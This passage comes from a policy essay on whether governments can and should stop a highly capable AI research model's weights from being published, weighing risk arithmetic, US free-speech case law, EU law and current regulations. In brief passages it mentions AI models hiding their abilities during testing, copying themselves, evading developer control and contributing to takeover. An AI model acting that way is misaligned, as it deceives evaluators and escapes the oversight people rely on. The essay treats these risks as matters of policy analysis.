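In the extinction case, the value of the legitimate uses hardly affects the answer. Even if they were worth a thousand times as much, the break-even probability would be only one in 4,000. The answer depends mainly on whether *p* is 0.8% or something like one in ten million, which is 80,000 times smaller. No current test can distinguish between those two values, and an expert warning that multiplies the odds by eight closes very little of the gap between them.

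### When is it worth waiting?

Officials can also delay publication for further testing. In the disruption case, suppose the $20 billion benefit arrives evenly over two years. Publishing at once is worth $12 billion on average, after subtracting the expected loss of $8 billion. Waiting six months gives up $5 billion of the benefit. But if further tests during the delay would catch 80% of the cases in which Juniper is dangerous, with no false alarms, the expected loss falls to $1.6 billion. Waiting is then worth about $13 billion, which makes it the best of the three options, followed by publishing now and then never publishing.

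With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing immediately only if the tests catch at least 63% of the dangerous cases. If they caught only half, waiting would be worth about $11 billion, and the developer should publish immediately.

The loss from delay can also be greater than this example suggests, because models go out of date. K3 was Moonshot's best open model for only a hundred days.

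Commey calculates what a defender-first window achieves. If selected defenders put protection in place at an average rate of *μ* per year and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance that they finish before the public release, and before adversaries find a substitute, is

*μ*/(*μ* + λ) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + λ)*τ*))

With the baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month window works about 60% of the time, a one-year window 70% and an unlimited one 72%, so extending the window beyond a year adds little. If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, with rates of 0.5 and 4, a one-year window works only 11% of the time.

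For self-improvement, the window would be used to finish tests rather than install protection. Suppose testers need six months on average to reach a conclusion about Juniper, and an equally good open model appears after four months on average. The rates are then 2 and 3 per year, so testers would finish first in only 40% of cases, even if Juniper were withheld indefinitely. In the other 60%, their conclusion would still help with the next decision, but it would come too late to keep that level of ability out of public hands.

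The framework by Tse and colleagues includes waiting as an option. It sorts models into three zones. Developers publish models in the green zone. For those in the yellow zone, they use staged release, or give vetted or hosted access while they evaluate whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, they suspend the release. Tse and colleagues cite Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of waiting, because vetted security partners evaluated the model first and Z.ai released the weights only after the safety evaluations. This is Z.ai's own account, but it shows that a developer that publishes its best models has at least accepted the principle of waiting.

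### Could an assumed loss forbid every release?

When the possible loss is large enough, this kind of reasoning would block every release. Even a small translation model might contribute to a catastrophe through some very unlikely chain of events. If its weights are worth $10 million to users and the possible loss is $8,000 trillion, any chance above one in 800 million would rule out publication. If the loss includes all future generations, a far smaller chance would be enough. Nobody can prove that the probability is below such thresholds.

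One answer is that withholding a model can also lead to losses nobody can undo. An intruder might take over a hosted system that everyone relies on, or a government might capture the company that runs it. Commey allows for such losses under controlled access but sets them to zero in the baseline. Analysts who assign publication an enormous loss that is only barely possible have to do the same for withholding. They then cannot tell which of the two losses is larger, because the size of both is unknown.

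Officials could also ignore risks below some threshold, much as the British nuclear industry treats very small risks as broadly acceptable. But any threshold is partly arbitrary, and it would have to be much lower for human extinction than for a single death.

It seems better to count a catastrophic loss only if somebody has explained how the model could cause it and tests support the decisive step in that explanation. The translation model could then be released, but Juniper could not, because in the imagined warning it completed 11 of 20 month-long research projects. The objection is therefore strong when someone has merely assumed the loss, but weak when testers have already observed part of the danger.

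A large *L* also makes any reduction in risk from publication more valuable. If outside researchers used Juniper's weights to reduce the probability of human extinction by even one in a million, that would be worth $8 billion, four times the other benefits in the table. For the most extreme losses, whether publication raises or lowers the total risk matters far more than its commercial value.

### Greenblatt's assessment

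In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Soon afterward, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* whether it would be bad to publish the weights of models with that ability.

Greenblatt estimated that publication would kill an average of around 100,000 people a year, compared with a world that had only well-protected closed models at that level. In most years nobody would die, but occasionally a pandemic might kill millions. He put the toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million and thought publication would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so his estimate also depends on a larger increase or worse pandemics.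 He also worried that early attacks would attract attention and imitators.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large. He would have judged publication harmful if nothing else mattered.

But he also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, mostly through later, much more powerful systems. Open weights help safety researchers outside the companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thought these effects probably reduced the later danger enough to outweigh the deaths.

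A small reduction would be enough. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so cutting that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. But Greenblatt did not estimate how much open weights help, and he acknowledged that they also help outsiders make AI more capable, which is probably bad. An equally small increase in the risk of takeover would reverse his conclusion. He called publication "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and would not campaign for or against it.

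Greenblatt thought open weights would be much less valuable if developers gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He would have opposed publication if he had expected governments and companies to handle the later risks competently.

He took a different view of the danger of self-improvement. He thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He also objected to releases that reveal important training methods competitors don't yet know.

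AI has probably passed that 1.5 mark inside Anthropic, if METR is right about the recent acceleration and its main cause. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind, so at an organisation with Anthropic's staff and chips they may be near or past Greenblatt's limit, though nobody seems to have measured this. In 2025 he guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that capable, so he saw little need to campaign against their release. That guess looks less reliable now that Moonshot and Amazon have published the weights of their strongest open models within a month of each other.

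Readers challenged Greenblatt's estimate of the benefit. One looked for safety research that used DeepSeek's largest open models and found very little, because researchers mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models and withhold large ones with almost no loss to safety research. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and would move to bigger ones over time, but he saw a substantial chance of further open releases "basically not mattering".

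Another reader feared that a dangerous model would hide its abilities during testing, the developer would publish it, and copies would then spread on their own. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that people know roughly what a model can do when they decide to publish it, but that assumption becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests.

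## Does freedom of speech and research allow such a restriction?

If officials ordered Juniper's American developer not to publish the weights, the developer could challenge the order under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". The outcome would depend on whether a file of numbers counts as speech, how good a reason the government needs to restrict it if it does, and whether officials may stop a publication in advance. No court seems to have answered these questions for model weights, and lawyers disagree about them. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left only a "narrow path" to federal regulation. Others think the developer would probably lose.

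### The encryption cases

The nearest precedents come from the 1990s, when US export rules treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and a paper describing its algorithm. The State Department refused him permission to share them, and he sued.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) describes the court rulings in Bernstein's case. The trial court held that both the paper and the program's source code, the version that people write and read, were speech. It was also ready to protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs after translating the source code. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. It reasoned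 that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

The panel's opinion has no legal force today because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The dispute ended before the full court ruled. Other judges still cite the panel's reasoning, and many programmers remember the case as establishing that "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks it established only that code can be speech, which leaves open whether a particular piece of code is speech.

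Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court did not decide whether the export rules on encryption were lawful, but sent the case back to the trial court because the government had just relaxed them. The decision still binds federal courts in four states, but it concerns only source code.

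*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Eric Corley had posted it on his hacker magazine's website, and film studios obtained an order under a copyright law to make him take it down. The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code can be speech. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* quotes its reason, that code often conveys information "capable of comprehension and assessment by a human being". But the court upheld the order because the law was aimed at what the program did, not at the information it conveyed. The decision is still good law in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. It is probably the most useful of the three for a government that wants to restrict weights, because it allows code to be restricted even when it is speech.

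### Are weights speech?

Civil-society groups cited these cases when NTIA asked for comments on open weights in 2024. CDT advised that the government might have to tailor its policies to the First Amendment. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

Rozenshtein replies that people do not use weights to tell each other things. In his example of a toy model, anyone who knows a little of the programming language Python can follow the source code, but even a skilled engineer can learn nothing by reading the list of numbers that makes up the weights. To understand a model, people have to run it or analyse it with other software. Its weights are therefore more like object code than source code, and courts since the *Bernstein* trial have been reluctant to treat object code as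 protected expression.

Researchers learn a lot from having the weights, but Rozenshtein argues that this doesn't make the weights speech, using an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let somebody take it apart, but that doesn't make the lock speech. If an object counted as speech because people could learn from it, every object would be speech.

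Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that nobody writes weights either. An automated process produces them, so no person is using them to convey a particular message. This matters because a work can keep its protection even when people can't read it. The judges in *Corley* thought that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel, but no engineer chose the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 the way a novelist chooses words.

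Engineers chose the training data and decided how the model should behave. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares such choices to editing. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social-media company's selection of posts as expression. He also argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject both arguments. They say a model intends nothing, so its answers are not speech, and users have no free-speech right to receive them. Salib, the law professor who doubts that AI systems would want to improve themselves, argues in a 2024 law-review article that a model's answers aren't protected speech, but that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

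All three deal mainly with what models produce. Even if Barthold is right, the government could let everyone use Juniper on its developer's servers and forbid only the download. Rozenshtein accepts that withholding weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. He thinks this exception is minor because most people use hosted models. It would matter more to someone who wants to discuss politics or religion with a model that no company can monitor.

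Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights, but their American readers do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. So an American who wants to download the next Kimi model might have a case against a restriction, even though its Chinese developer, Moonshot, does not.

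Rozenshtein seems to be right that weights are not speech in themselves, but a court might still find that restricting them burdens the speech of people who use the model. The Supreme Court left a similar question open in January 2025, when it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and asked whether the government's reasons were good enough.

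### How good a reason does the government need?

The answer depends on how a court classifies the restriction.

| The court's view of the restriction | Standard | What the government has to justify |
|---|---|---|
| It does not affect speech | Rational basis | A reasonable connection between the rule and a legitimate aim |
| It affects speech only because of what the weights can do | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim unrelated to suppressing expression, and no greater burden on speech than that aim requires |
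| It targets speech because of what it communicates | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way of achieving it |

A rule that applied to models able to carry out long AI research projects would probably face intermediate scrutiny, as the copyright law did in *Corley*. A rule against models that criticise the government would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly fail. Another Lawfare article disputes the first prediction, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", in which case even a safety rule would face strict scrutiny.

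The level of scrutiny matters most when a court considers alternatives to a ban. The developer could defeat the order under strict scrutiny by showing that vetted access or a six-month delay would protect the public equally well. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the government to choose the least restrictive measure, but the order still can't burden much more speech than necessary.

The government also needs evidence. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television, the lead opinion required it to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would in fact reduce them. Juniper's 11 completed research projects would help the government meet the first requirement. The second may be harder to meet, because if a Chinese company is likely to publish an equally good model within four months, the developer can argue that the order achieves almost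 nothing. In 2024, NTIA similarly noted that the risks will persist if other countries able to develop such models do not restrict them.

How firmly experts must agree depends on which precedent a court follows. California banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing psychologists who had linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 2011 because the studies showed correlation, not causation. It held that under strict scrutiny the state bore the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof" was not enough. But a year earlier, the Court had upheld a ban on teaching foreign terrorist groups how to use international law peacefully. It deferred to the government's view of national security and didn't require proof of every link between the teaching and later violence. In the TikTok case, it again gave weight to predictions about what a foreign government might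 do.

The stakes of self-improvement resemble those in the security cases, but the science behind the warnings is at least as unsettled as the psychology of video games. A court would probably defer more to a rule that Congress wrote after hearing the experts than to one that an agency issued alone on the basis of one disputed estimate.

### Stopping a publication in advance

Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licence requirements that block publication in advance. Punishing people afterwards is usually easier to justify, because the public has at least seen what they published. But punishing someone after they release model weights would come too late.

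The leading case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The New York Times began publishing it in June 1971, and the government obtained a temporary court order to stop it. Fifteen days later the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that the government had not justified the order. The justices in the majority gave separate reasons. Potter Stewart, whose opinion later courts have often used as the test, would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

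The expert's warning about Juniper meets only part of that test. The damage would be irreparable, but it is neither certain nor immediate, because the expert warns of a rise in risk from 0.2% to 1% over two years.

In 1979, one judge did stop a publication on grounds much closer to the warning condition. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Some scientists who gave evidence warned that the article would help other countries build the bomb, while others considered its contents already public.

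The judge, Robert Warren, didn't think readers could build a bomb from the article, because that took a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster by sparing it some dead ends. This is very similar to the concern that a well-equipped company could use published weights to speed up its research. Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

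The order lasted about six months. Other people worked out much of the same information, and in September a newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter containing it. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. No higher court approved Warren's reasoning, so the case is weak authority. It still shows that a judge may accept an argument based on the risk of irreversible catastrophe, and that such an order achieves little once somebody else publishes the same information.

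The fact that publication can't be undone has since helped the government in court. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend a federal restriction on posting files for 3D-printed guns while the publisher's lawsuit continued. The court reasoned that files posted during the lawsuit would stay online for ever even if the publisher lost, but that the publisher could still post them later if it waited and won. The same reasoning would favour keeping Juniper's weights private during a lawsuit, though not necessarily after it.

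### Building a licence that a court might accept

A licence for publishing weights would be a prior restraint only if weights are speech. If they aren't, the government could treat Juniper like a new aircraft or drug, whose maker needs approval before selling it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses both industries as templates and concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

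Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises the government not to rely on that conclusion. He considers the status of weights unclear and proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing regime regardless. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update*, which summarises the article, he thinks the only realistic tool at present is the export-control system, which would let the government restrict models with few checks. He finds neither outcome of a court challenge to its use appealing. If the government lost, it could for a time have no power over releases, and if it won, officials would keep a largely unchecked power.

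This is good advice even if you are confident that weights are not speech. The protections require some time and paperwork from the government, which could lose the whole system if a court ruled against it. Officials can also misuse a licence whatever its legal status. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that the executive can already impose serious sanctions on an AI company without fixed thresholds, a specific statute or a duty to publish its reasons. A future administration could use that freedom against a company whose model it considered "too woke".

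Courts have defined such protections in other fields. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the licensing system lacked three safeguards: the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period, and the court must decide promptly. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion found similar faults in the encryption rules, which gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm final deadline and left applicants without effective judicial review.

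A licensing rule that does not depend on a publication's content may need fewer safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large events in its parks without all of the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city did not judge what anyone planned to say. But the Court still expected clear standards and effective judicial review.

### Would the proposed test pass?

As it stands, the test would make a poor licensing standard. The word "substantial" worked well enough in *Sony* because a court applied it after the recorder was on sale. Under a licensing scheme, an official could refuse a model the government disliked by calling its uses insubstantial.

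The uses condition also conflicts with a basic principle of American free-speech law, that speakers do not have to prove their speech is useful. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed that courts weigh the value of speech against its harm to society to decide whether it is protected. The Supreme Court called the idea "startling and dangerous". If model weights are speech, a court would therefore reject the weighing reading for deciding which models deserve protection. Legitimate uses would still help the court judge how much lawful activity an order would prevent and whether a narrower order would be enough.

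"Experts warn" is even less precise, since it lets officials choose the experts. It would be better to treat a warning as evidence for a finding that the law defines in advance, such as that the model can complete a certain share of a fixed set of research projects after a certain amount of fine-tuning. The agency would have to make that finding itself and publish its reasons. A developer could then run the tests before applying, and a judge could check whether the agency had followed the rule.

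The precautionary view conflicts with free-speech law over who bears the burden of proof. MIRI wants the developer to show that publication is safe, but under both intermediate and strict scrutiny the government has to justify the restriction. Congress could adopt MIRI's rule if weights are not speech. Otherwise, it could perhaps compromise by requiring developers to hand over the weights and their test results for examination, though the government would still have to prove the danger. That would at least prevent a developer from winning because nobody else had been able to test the model.

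Testing and court review may also take longer than a developer's release schedule allows. In a 1971 case about photographs that customs officers had seized as obscene, the Supreme Court gave the government 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. On that timetable a decision about Juniper would take at most 74 days, but testers need six months on average, so they would often not have finished. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model, which is too soon for either the court or the testers. Officials would need notice well before the planned release, and a judge might have to approve a temporary order based on incomplete tests. The judge could hear secret evidence in private, as the courts did in the cases about the Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb.

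### The European position

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the Union's institutions, and its member states when they apply EU law. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas "regardless of frontiers". Article 13 requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that academic freedom be respected. A university that wanted to publish a model could rely on both, and a company could also invoke its freedom to conduct a business under Article 16.

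None of these rights is absolute. Under Article 52, a restriction must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be a necessary and proportionate way to pursue an aim in the general interest or protect other people's rights. To judge proportionality, courts usually ask whether the measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is reasonable compared with the benefit.

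The last of these steps is close to the weighing reading of the test, so that reading fits European law much better than American law. Whether weights are speech also matters less in Europe, because even if they are not, a court can apply the same proportionality test to the restriction on research or business.

European judges are also less hostile to prior restraints. The European Court of Human Rights, whose case law guides how the Charter is interpreted, allows them but examines them with particular care. The British government had obtained orders against newspapers that wanted to report on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs. In 1991 the court accepted the orders for the period before the book appeared in the United States, but not afterwards, when anyone could obtain it. The same reasoning would allow an order against Juniper while no comparable model was available,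 and would require officials to lift it once one became available.

EU law also explicitly allows precaution. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed for fear that it would make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, challenged the ban and lost in 2002. The court held that the authorities may act before a risk is certain and may depart from their scientists' advice if they explain why on scientific grounds. But they can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, and they first need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. The case concerned health and trade, so a court might demand more where expression or research was at stake. Still, it suggests that one expert's unsupported warning would not be enough to justify a restriction in the EU, though a warning backed by tests might be.

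### Freedom of research as a value

People can think a restriction is lawful and still object to it for the sake of science. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if everyone can see each piece as soon as somebody fits it, because nobody, including the person in charge, knows in advance who will be able to use it. Openness also lets others find mistakes. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, outsiders could not check its results. Nobel and colleagues count independent oversight among the benefits of openness in AI.

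There is also a political argument against such a restriction. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Nico Perrino on the most important free speech fight*, which presents the views of the American free-speech group FIRE, argues that science exists partly because people refused to let authorities decide what others may know. It adds that governments rarely give up such powers voluntarily. If officials can withhold a model because it is too good at research, they might later withhold other research as too dangerous to share.

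Supporters of restriction usually reply that scientists in other fields already accept limits. Medical researchers need approval for experiments on people. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own work on combining DNA from different organisms, then resumed it under containment rules. But most such rules govern how researchers do an experiment and leave them free to publish the result. Disputes over publication, like the one over bird flu, are less common and have seldom ended in a permanent ban.

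Nuclear physicists have withheld results before. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, who had seen that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb, asked colleagues not to publish measurements of the neutrons it released. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and within weeks German physicists had told their government that a new explosive might be possible. The next year Enrico Fermi agreed to withhold his finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers tested less pure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. Historians disagree about how much this held them back. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Western journals had stopped printing papers on the subject and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

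The example supports temporary silence about a specific danger, especially when scientists themselves see the reason for it. It also shows a weakness in applying Polanyi's argument to self-improvement. Openness is valuable because it makes research faster, but if AI systems are doing the research, speed may be the danger. Someone who fears that new generations of AI will follow each other within weeks won't be reassured that sharing helps everyone make discoveries sooner.

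The freedom to study something is also different from the freedom to distribute it. A chemist may study nerve agents in an approved laboratory but may not mail samples to strangers. If the government withheld only Juniper's weights, researchers could still publish papers about the model, criticise it and test it through hosted access. The restriction would therefore be milder than a ban on research. It would also roughly match the law, under which papers and readable source code have the best claim to protection.

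Unfortunately, that line does not match the danger very closely. A paper that explained how to train an automated researcher might help a well-equipped competitor more than the finished weights would, and it would be much harder to restrict. And if only Juniper's developer may study the model's internals, freedom of research becomes that company's privilege. Giving independent researchers vetted access would reduce that unfairness, provided someone other than the developer decides who gets it.

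## What do existing rules and proposals do, and would a restriction work?

A court might accept a narrow rule against publishing Juniper's weights, but hardly any government has written one. Most existing rules make developers test, document or report, and then let them decide whether to publish. Whether a rule applies usually depends on how much computation went into training the model, because a developer knows this before release. Suppose Juniper took 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and its developer earns more than $500 million a year.

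### How Washington kept its options open

In July 2024, four months after MIRI and CDT submitted their opposing advice, NTIA reported that there was too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. Meanwhile, it wanted officials to choose indicators for each danger, such as a test score, and decide in advance what level would make them consider acting and what they might do. Possible responses included allowing only hosted access, requiring a licence before release and banning distribution completely. NTIA wanted officials to restrict access only where the added risks "substantially outweigh" the added benefit. This is a version of the weighing reading that favours publication, since a model whose risks slightly exceeded its benefits would still be released.

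The plan depends on early warning. Closed models usually gain an ability first, so officials can study them before an open model catches up. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway", and a restriction works best during it. If the runway is now three months, as Raschka's estimate implies, an agency that spent 74 days getting a refusal through the courts would have about two and a half weeks left to notice the problem and test the model. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

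In January 2025 the Commerce Department, NTIA's parent, issued the binding AI Diffusion rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces to a 2023 executive order. Published weights were exempt because Commerce judged that, for the time being, the benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks. Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, since restricting them would achieve little when a better model was free to download. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

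Under the Diffusion rule, Juniper's developer would generally have needed permission to send the weights to one customer in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download, because American export law normally leaves published technology alone. The Commerce Department can make exceptions, as it did in 2020 for files that let a machine produce a gun, so it could presumably make one for model weights. The Trump administration withdrew the Diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, so it was never tested in practice.

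### Open models with systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts most general-purpose models published under a free licence from much of the documentation it otherwise requires. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The developer may contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable.

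Juniper is twenty times over the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks it found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The act's preamble calls early notice especially important for planned open releases, because compliance may be harder once the weights are out. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall wouldn't reach copies people had already downloaded, so the Commission would have to act before publication, but the law doesn't require the developer to wait for approval.

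EU law addresses self-improvement more clearly than the American laws do. Its preamble lists models "training other models" as an example of systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which treats AI that creates or improves other AI on its own as a possible cause of loss of control. Neither text sets a level of research ability at which a model must not be released. Under the code, developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the Commission judges whether they have met their obligations.

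### California, New York and Illinois

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to make a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which the state passed a year later, mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A legislative committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach".

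New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

None of these laws would keep Juniper's weights private. Reporting duties also work better for hosted models than for open ones, because a company that has published Juniper cannot see what users do and may have nothing to report. Yearly audits are slow compared with releases. Moonshot published K3's successor after a hundred days, and at that pace three models could come out between audits.

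California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk cites estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached it, and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. So the law didn't cover Kimi K3, although K3 topped an important ranking. SB 53 also doesn't treat self-improvement as a danger in its own right. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control, but only if more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured, or the damage could exceed $1 billion. An outsider who secretly used Juniper to build a successor would meet that definition only if something then went badly wrong.

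### Federal measures in 2026

Federal testing before release is voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a process for developers to share their strongest models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a pending bill under which outside auditors would regularly evaluate how well companies reduce risk, in a program run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These audits might expose a careless developer, but they would focus more on the company's practices than on any single release.

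The same month, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power. On 12 June it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. The order worked because Anthropic had not published the weights. If it had, people with copies could have kept running the models.

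The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used against its intruder. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that it came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. The British testers found a larger gap in hacking ability, but customers who had just lost access to Fable could download a reasonable substitute.

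### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed a licensing system that would cover open-weight models. A company would need a licence to export any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above two trillion weights, among them Kimi K3. A developer could avoid that limit by keeping a model just under it. The ranking test is harder to avoid, but the draft doesn't say whose rankings count, and a model might qualify by being popular. None of the three triggers measures how well a model can do AI research.

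The draft also completely bans the export of systems that are highly successful at running malicious code, escaping a closed test environment or replicating themselves, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Self-replication is relevant to the fear that a copy of a model might try to improve itself, but the draft lists it as a hacking ability.

China's planned AI export curbs would exempt technology that is already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports of open-source AI would get simpler treatment, such as automatic licences. Colville thinks the main question is whether the rules will just add paperwork or become a new way to control what Chinese companies publish. The exemption gives those companies a reason to publish quickly, before the rules become final. The commerce ministry says it wants to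 prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, though ChinaTalk thinks the part about frontier models is mostly about protecting intellectual property.

### Testing, tiers and a trade

In July, Amodei proposed on Anthropic's website that developers test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He did not include self-improvement among the risks to test for. Alignment tests might detect a model that resists control, but a model that follows instructions and can do a month of AI research in a day could pass all three kinds of test.

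What happens after a failed test matters as much as the test. Anthropic's wider plan is modeled on aviation and would let the government block or reverse a deployment, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The evaluator in OpenAI's rival plan could not block a deployment. A power to reverse is useless once weights are published, so officials would have to block Juniper's release beforehand. Under OpenAI's plan, they would receive a report on Juniper but could not act on it.

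*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, with a model's tier depending on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety "rather than ideology or commercial pressure". Juniper might start with hosted access for everyone and vetted access to the weights for a few research groups, then move to full publication if the evidence supported it. Most businesses would lose little. But current tests can't demonstrate that a model as strong as Juniper is safe to publish, so somebody would have to decide how much doubt to accept at each tier.

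The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* addresses the opposite concern, that American companies publish too few open-weight models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. American releases are also one-off, so firms can't plan around them. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security and on preventing the copying of their models. The paper proposes granting this protection in return for capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each released only after passing an independent risk evaluation. It acknowledges that the range of suitable models is narrow, since each must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, without giving away the company's secrets.

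This proposal gives legitimate uses more weight than any of the others, because the purpose of the exchange is to serve them. But a company that would rather sell hosted access might be happy for its model to fail the evaluation, so the evaluators would have to guard against companies exaggerating danger as well as concealing it. They would also have to test for self-improvement for it to count in the evaluation.

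### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

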